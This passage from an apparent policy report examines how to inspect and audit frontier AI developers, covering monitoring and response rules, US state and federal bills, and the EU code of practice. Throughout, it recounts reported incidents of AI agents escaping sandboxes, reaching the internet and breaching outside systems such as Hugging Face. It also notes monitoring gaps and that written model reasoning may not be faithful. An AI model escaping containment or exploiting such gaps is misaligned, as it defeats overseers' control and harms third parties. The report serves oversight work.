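- the cluster's record of when the job stopped and who restarted it;
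- the history of changes to coverage, alert priorities and paging hours.

The times should come from systems that the responders can't edit. The inspector would then read every highest-priority alert in the period and a random sample of the others, weighted toward nights, weekends and holidays. The inspector should look more closely at alerts that somebody downgraded, or cleared in the last few minutes before the limit. The inspector should also pick some jobs that produced no alerts from the cluster's list and check whether the monitor was running. Inspections should include a drill as well, because it gives better evidence than records. The inspector could send a harmless false alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time the response.

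A developer could meet this rule and still fail in practice, partly because the rule doesn't limit how long an agent can misbehave before the monitoring system surfaces it. The rule allows 30 minutes from that point until the alert goes out, and another 30 minutes from the alert until the job stops. NDTV Profit, reporting on a longer description of the system that OpenAI published on 29 October, writes that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for its frontier reinforcement learning and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. With that change, an agent could misbehave for up to 90 minutes without anyone breaking the rule.

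Working hours can also affect whether a response counts as on time. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language report on the October post, lists limits that OpenAI admitted. False alarms are so common that only alerts from frontier training page staff at any hour. Pages for most other work go out during office hours, and OpenAI has switched off pages for internal Codex traffic. If the second half-hour starts when somebody receives a page, a team could answer Friday night's alert on Monday and record the response as on time.

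Staff could also clear alerts too readily. "Conclusively" is not defined, so a tired engineer at minute 29 could clear an alert to avoid stopping a colleague's expensive run. An inspector should therefore reopen a sample of cleared alerts and check whether the evidence supports each decision.

A monitor that misses problems is the hardest failure to find, because a monitor that never raises a flag produces a perfect compliance record. OpenAI's investigators rely partly on the agent's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning. An inspector can't tell from logs whether the reasoning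 is faithful, but can run records of known incidents through the monitor and count how many it catches.

### The September alert and the July replay

The rule had its first public test within five weeks. On Sunday 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet from a sandbox that should have had no live connection. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the times from OpenAI's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first connected, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

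If the alert had the highest priority, as a real escape to the internet presumably should, OpenAI detected the escape well within its limit but stopped the run about two hours late. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and that this caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. The August rule should have settled the matter, since nobody could have shown that the alert was false. Perhaps the responders didn't know the rule well, or had come to rely on the automatic stop. A drill would probably have exposed either problem.

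OpenAI's October account gives slightly rounder figures, with detection within 15 minutes and human review three minutes later. As Business Today notes, this let the team investigate while the run was still under way, but the rule called for a pause for most of that time. According to NDTV Profit, some critical alerts can now pause a job automatically. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still building a safeguard that would pause a job whenever nobody clears a critical alert within 30 minutes.

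The October post also reports that OpenAI tested its new monitors on a replay of the July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. By OpenAI's own figures, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as believing that its responders would have had time to intervene. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay, and that OpenAI gives no detection rates.

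The result is plausible, but this was a fairly easy test. OpenAI's engineers built the new monitors after studying the July incident, and agents in a recording can't adapt to being monitored. The replay also covers only detection, whereas in September the slow part was the response. Still, if the figures are right, even a delay as long as September's would have left more than a day to spare in July, though a faster attack would leave much less time.

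### What could an inspector have found beforehand?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They were running with reduced safeguards.

The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default. OpenAI has since confirmed that its misalignment monitors were off during the evaluations in which the incident began. An inspector could easily have found this gap at any time by comparing the jobs running on the cluster with the jobs being monitored. But the gap may not have broken any rule. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training because it considered those the riskiest. To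 object, an inspector would have needed the authority to conduct an adequacy review and find that OpenAI had ranked the risks wrongly.

The company's own records also contained a warning. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. The breach of Hugging Face began more than six weeks later, on 11 July. An inspector who read the open incident reports in June would have asked who was responsible for this one and what had changed since. OpenAI accepts that early signals could have led it to act sooner. However, the May report is easier to notice in hindsight. According to The Decoder, many evaluations were running at once and producing more data than employees could keep up with, so an inspector might also have missed it.

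The test's design showed that a single software flaw might be enough to make it unsafe, because OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards on the assumption that the models would stay in the sandbox. Inspectors could not have been expected to find the flaw that the agents used, since nobody knew about it, but they can always ask what happens if an assumption like that fails.

Anthropic's incidents were broadly similar. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Claude models reaching the internet from supposedly sealed test environments, then getting into outside organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three organisations were affected and that the evaluations, some of them as early as April, had been misconfigured. Configuration is one of the easiest things to check in advance, because staff can try to reach an outside address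 from inside the environment before any agent starts work.

September's gap would have been harder to find. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that it survived the hardening that followed July. There is little reason to think that a visiting inspector would have found it before OpenAI's own testers. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the automatic stop did not, which an inspector might have discovered.

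Outsiders with good access have found gaps of this kind. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, tested OpenAI's older monitoring for three weeks in July and August. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found. METR originally wrote in its notice that OpenAI had fixed all of them, but corrected this on 29 October.

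### Requests, visits and residents

The easiest way to inspect a developer is to ask for records. This works well for a signed approval, but much less well for standing procedures at a frontier developer, where there is too much evidence to hand over. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the company's review of past incidents as a search through "petabytes of agent activity logs". If the developer's staff run the searches, they also decide what the inspector sees, so the inspector needs to be able to search the logs directly.

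An announced visit also lets inspectors conduct interviews and follow up on odd answers. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days after the Hugging Face incident. Their report states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement is worth requiring in every inspection report because it lets readers judge how much the company's control over the text affected the findings. A company can prepare for an announced visit, which is a serious drawback when investigators want to observe routine work but matters little when they are reconstructing an old incident.

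An inspector who visits a meat plant or chemical site unannounced can see the state of the floor. There is less to see at an AI developer, but an inspector could instead search the logs or run a drill without notice, and could do either remotely. Developers can fairly object that a standing connection that lets outsiders into sensitive systems is itself a target for thieves. Having the inspector work on the company's own machines, under its ordinary security rules, would reduce that risk.

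Resident inspectors work permanently on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's do at each operating nuclear power plant. Federal rules give them immediate access on the same terms as the plant's regular employees and forbid staff to announce that an inspector has arrived. A resident can learn which procedures people skip when they are busy, something logs don't record. The government pays these inspectors, and the commission can order a reactor shut down. The usual worry is that residents adopt their hosts' point of view, which is a reason to rotate them.

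### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company and give them access like an employee's. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September they and other technology executives signed a White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

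Anthropic moved first, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this sort of commercial tie. Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

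METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks.

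OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four assessors are more limited. Apollo Research, for example, will have a team of six at the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. He seems to be right on the published terms, although OpenAI calls this a first phase.

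The comparison with bank examiners has drawn criticism. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks get whole teams. Six people could sample alerts and run drills, but they could hardly also read every risk report and design their own tests. The difference in authority matters more. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for a government that chose them and can act on what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and set the terms, and the published agreements don't let an evaluator stop a run.

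### Who can order a stop?

For now, developers mostly inspect and enforce their standing procedures themselves. Under the 30-minute rule, OpenAI's responders can pause a job. The company's leadership makes larger decisions, with oversight from a board committee.

Developers do use their power to pause work. In July 2026 OpenAI suspended internal access to its long-running model. In August it disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it had also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. After the September escape it stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days. These pauses were expensive, and they are good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes stop without an order. But OpenAI decided when each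 pause ended. In September it required proof that it had closed the gap and further attacks by its own testers before training could restart. An inspector could have checked both conditions, but no outsider had to agree before training resumed on 1 October.

Several American politicians want someone other than AI companies to control the shutdown of dangerous systems. Stan describes a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A Senate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would instead leave control of shutdowns with the companies. On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

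Experts doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres and the developer may not control all of them. This objection is serious for a model in public use but weaker for a training run or an internal test, where the developer controls the job. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic began in settings like these, but even there, September's automatic stop failed. The regular checks in Newsom's order may therefore be more useful than the switch.

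### Breaches and whistleblowers

A developer that breaks a voluntary rule faces bad publicity and perhaps questions from an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an industry-wide probe into AI companies. If a statute makes the rule binding, the developer may also face fines. The size of the fine matters less than what triggers it. If every late pause cost a developer money, staff would have a reason to mark doubtful alerts as false. OpenAI published its September report, including the two-and-a-half-hour delay, five days after the incident. A sensible regulator would treat a promptly reported late pause as a fault to fix and retest, and save heavy penalties for altered logs, secretly disabled monitors and concealed breaches.

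Hidden breaches are often discovered only because an employee reports them. Logs don't record that a manager pressured a responder to clear an alert, or that everyone on a team knows a control doesn't work. According to The Decoder, an anonymous OpenAI employee told *TIME* after the July incident that models had broken out of sandboxes before.

Employees can take a risk by speaking openly to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Developers need rules about secrets because a careless leak could help someone steal a model.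 But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, embedded evaluators will learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. An inspector should have a right to these interviews and a channel for receiving reports that the employer can't trace. The inspector must also be able to search the logs, because they make it easy to confirm a tip that somebody disabled a monitor on a certain night, which would otherwise be very hard to prove.

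### When the developer rewrites the rule

Inspection and enforcement don't help if a developer can drop a rule once it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A compliance auditor in March would have had to judge Anthropic by the weaker promise, and could have found no violation in conduct that would have breached the policy in January.

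A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the pause may achieve little except to put the careless one ahead. Amodei's call in September for a slower pace across the industry is consistent with this view, but a company that simply didn't want to stop alone would say the same.

OpenAI's reasons for flexibility are more practical. By its estimate, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Round-the-clock paging for every job would wake people for false alarms until they stopped paying attention. The technology also changes quickly. In August OpenAI described its small detectors as the first stage of monitoring, but by October frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic bypassed them and went to a more capable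 reviewer. A law that fixed the August design would have made that change harder.

Changes to rules can also be improvements, as when OpenAI introduced the 30-minute rule. A law could therefore let developers tighten a procedure immediately, but require them to give notice and reasons before loosening one and to keep the stricter version in force for any run already under way. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge, but not during a run that the pledge covered.

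## What do current laws and bills require?

A statute can make a developer's promises binding, but developers can still rewrite those promises fairly easily. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois' take effect in January 2027, and the European Union has been able to fine developers of the most capable models since August 2026. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The state and EU laws broadly require developers to assess severe risks, write down how they handle them and report what they find. They differ on whether an outsider checks the work and whether that check covers compliance or adequacy.

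### California and New York

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects its model weights and manages risks from internal use. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

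The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It lists the topics a company's framework must cover but sets no minimum standards for them, so compliance depends mostly on whether the company follows what it wrote. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including for failure to follow the framework. The law doesn't require outside audits or give outside assessors a right to see the records behind a report.

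*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this design. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to choose their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The evidence can then inform later laws. This is a reasonable start when nobody knows which practices work, but California has done much more to set up company discretion and disclosure than government verification. The report itself recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

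The statute counts loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody reported an injury when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that breach would have to qualify on other grounds. The most likely ground is that a model used deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could argue either side, and the company is the first to decide whether the incident qualifies.

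Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York has largely followed it. DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires an outside audit. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

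### What must the Illinois auditor decide?

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and most of its duties. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

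Each year a large frontier developer must hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risk and a ban on false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as covering the framework requirements, which is slightly too narrow.

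The auditor's report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied". It must also explain any material deviations, recommend better processes for compliance, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have the power to do their jobs. The lead auditor must sign it. The act doesn't define substantial compliance or specify an assurance level, so a reader can't tell from the law how much work an auditor must do before issuing a clean report.

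The act doesn't require the auditor to give an opinion on whether the developer's measures are good enough. Its closest requirement is that the framework describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. An auditor can check that this review took place but doesn't have to say whether its conclusion was right.

Under the Illinois act, the developer in the earlier example that wanted to start internal use three weeks before release would owe no transparency report before internal use, because to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. The developer's framework would have to address extensive internal use, but the act doesn't define "extensively", so the auditor would probably have to accept the company's definition.

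Another weakness is that developers' duty to comply with their frameworks doesn't cover promises they make elsewhere. OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule in a post, so unless the company also put the rule in its framework, a late pause like the one in September wouldn't breach that duty. Developers therefore have some reason to keep their most precise promises out of their frameworks. The ban on materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk helps a little, since it would also apply to a post, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

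A developer may also loosen its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would have allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause, as long as it explained the change within that time.

### Independence, access and publication in Illinois

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. But the developer chooses the auditor and can keep the same one indefinitely, and the state doesn't license auditors. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, with which it runs a joint business group.

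The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits would make it hard to compare thousands of alerts with a cluster's list of jobs. The clause also doesn't mention interviews or live systems, so an auditor who wanted to interview night-shift staff or run an unannounced drill might have to negotiate with the developer.

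Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

The officials who enforce the law have a right only to a redacted copy of the audit report, even on request. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold some. But as the law is written, a developer could withhold a damaging passage from the attorney general as a trade secret. Officials would then have to challenge the redaction or find another legal way to get the text.

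A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Even for a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the published report will probably worry developers more than the fine.

### Which Illinois duties begin in 2027?

Accounts of the law's effective date differ. Before Pritzker signed the bill, The X Radio reported that lawmakers had moved it from 2027 to 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both give 1 January 2027 as the effective date, with some duties starting a year later.

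The statute's text supports the law firms' reading, since it sets a date of 1 January 2028 for only two duties, having a framework and hiring an auditor. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file an annual disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts, or pay $1,000 for each day they are late. The duties to publish transparency reports, report critical incidents within 72 hours, summarise internal-use risks and protect whistleblowers have no later date, so they begin when the act takes effect.

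In 2027, transparency reports must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This gap shouldn't matter much in practice, because California already requires such a framework.

The act requires a large developer to retain an auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The first audit report may appear well after January 2028, because the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and the 30-day period for publishing the report starts only when the developer receives it. The audit duty leaves open at least two of the seven things an auditable duty should settle, the standard and the deadline.

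### Does the EU's code require a safety case?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the act, and other companies must show it another way. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

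The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through its interface or source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than the American penalties.

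Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU act with the California and New York laws as rules under which developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Beyond disclosure, the EU code of practice requires a signatory to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before releasing it, and the signatory may release it only if they are. The signatory then sends the AI Office a model report containing "a detailed justification" for that conclusion, the safety margins it used, and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains almost the same duty.

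The model report comes close to a safety case. It covers the four parts that Buhl and colleagues describe: scope (the model and its expected use), objectives (the criteria for acceptable risk), arguments (the justification) and evidence (the results of evaluations). Its conclusion is also about risk, not about whether staff followed a procedure.

Although the code requires developers to write most of a safety case, it doesn't require them to set out each claim and link it to the evidence, so several pages of loosely connected prose might satisfy it. The developer also chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, within broad limits. Most importantly, nobody outside the company has to accept the argument before release, whereas a British offshore operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case before it can operate. The AI Office can object, but the model may already be on sale by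 then.

### A federal bill on adequacy

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It provides for both a compliance audit and an adequacy review. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, a requirement worded very similarly to Illinois'. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so companies would have less freedom to write ones that are easy to meet.

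Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the department. At least every six months, it would report on whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The bill requires "ongoing assessment" and prompt access to records, staff and systems, which is considerably more than Illinois gives its auditors. It doesn't go as far as embedding evaluators in the companies, although Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes it that way. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials could read it unredacted.

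To judge adequacy, a verifier needs a standard. The bill asks whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, with expected yearly benefits $B$, a yearly probability $p$ of catastrophe and harm $H$ if it happens, the safeguards are adequate if

$$B > pH.$$

Suppose a model is worth $30 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass a cost-benefit test at any yearly probability of catastrophe below 3%, a threshold most people would find alarming. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues instead capped the probability of a disaster at one in ten million, whatever the benefits. A cost-benefit test also lets gains to a developer and its customers offset risks to people who never use the model. Regulations could make the test stricter, but verifiers would still have to estimate $p$, and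 nobody knows how to do that reliably for a frontier model.

Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a good reason to be strict, but developers would still choose their own verifiers and might prefer lenient ones. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

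When a verifier recommends changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. A developer that refused access or missed its deadline could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as another violation. The text doesn't clearly penalise a developer that answers on time but leaves the problem unfixed. The department could, however, write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

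The government's strongest power would apply only to an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found one would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend development, release or internal use. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants officials to be able to force improvements earlier. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology made a similar point about outside testing in general, telling The Deep View that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

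The bill also treats any loss of control over a model as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for offering employees no way to report violations, whereas Illinois offers one.

### Where does the bill stand?

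The FRONTIER Act was still a bill at the start of December 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans for AI as not yet clear.

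The sponsors are also rewriting the part on state laws. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which could stop Illinois' audit before it begins. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which more protective state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the sponsors hadn't published the full text by the end of the month.

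A rival bill would have the government test models itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Before releasing a covered model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, its safety tests and its deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for dangerous cyber and weapons abilities. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The bill would give an outsider power over a release, but the review would focus on what the model can do and reveal less about how the company is run.

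### Rules for auditors, and a voluntary accord

Two Californian bills from 2025 concern the people who check AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. The approved body would have set much of the standard and needed enough access to apply it. This approach rewards developers for passing instead of fining them for refusing, but if the standard is weak, victims lose a claim and get little safety in return.

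AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence and conduct. It would not have required developers to hire an auditor. A register like this would complement Illinois' law, which requires audits but lets developers decide which auditors are competent.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers more of the industry, since Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed it, but no court can enforce it. It calls for an external auditor or evaluator, internal controls and a board committee. "Auditor or evaluator" is loose enough that a company might satisfy it by having an outsider test one model, without anyone checking whether the company follows its own rules.

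### Should duties fall on companies or models?

Most of these instruments combine a computing threshold for the model with a revenue or spending threshold for the company. In a June 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for relying mainly on the company threshold. They reasoned that training compute is a poor guide to a model's capabilities, and becomes a worse one as developers find ways to get more out of a model after its main training run. Like Brundage and colleagues, they also traced much of the danger to the company as a whole. A threshold based on a company's spending on AI research also spares small firms the cost of compliance.

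The events of 2026 support the concern about dangers inside AI companies. The monitoring gap that preceded the Hugging Face breach was in OpenAI's evaluation system, and a report on any single model could easily have missed it. The FRONTIER Act largely takes a company-level approach. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, a co-sponsor praises the spending test for sparing smaller innovators.

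Spending is also a better guide than revenue to which companies are at the frontier. A laboratory that spent $3 billion over three years and earned $60 million would count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under Illinois' law. But if it earned nothing, it would escape the main duties of both.

The most serious objection is that a small company could build a dangerous model. The California Legislature accepted this in its findings for *California SB 53* (2025), where it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed. Small companies become more likely to build such models as training gets cheaper. Yet the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend it to smaller companies.

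A sensible compromise is to put continuing duties, such as security and monitoring, on large companies and to require testing for any model with dangerous abilities, whoever built it. The EU comes closest to this testing rule because its threshold is based on computing power rather than revenue, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Audit, argument for safety, or neither? | If a developer fails |
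|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Neither | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Neither | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Audit of compliance | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force; companies choose whether to sign the code | Argument for safety, from companies that sign | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
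| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Audit of compliance, plus an outside adequacy review for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency suspension |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in the House | Neither; the NSA would review models | Usually no release until it carries out the NSA's recommendations |
| California SB 813 | Bill, as introduced in 2025 | Neither; certification is voluntary | No legal protection |
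| California AB 1405 | Bill, as proposed in 2025 | Neither; the rules apply to auditors | No duty on developers |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Outside audit or evaluation, as a voluntary pledge | No legal penalty |

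## What can an audit of a frontier developer establish?

The Illinois act requires annual audits from 2028 but does not specify how much work the auditor must do. One auditor could sign off after three weeks of reading documents and another after a year of tracing logs, and the second audit would establish much more. Since nobody has done one of these audits yet, the best guides are proposals that borrow from accounting and computer security, and a few voluntary reviews.

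### From scope to expiry

Suppose the developer with the model that finds software vulnerabilities hires an auditor in January 2028. The two must first agree on the audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit of one part of a company can mislead readers about the whole. For example, the developer may control the public version of its model well while its engineers use an internal version with wider permissions. Somebody may relax a filter or add a tool the day after the auditor tests the system. Safeguards on the public product also do little good if a thief can copy the weights from the training cluster and run the model without them. The developer will often prefer a narrow scope, so the audit report should list what the auditor left out and why.

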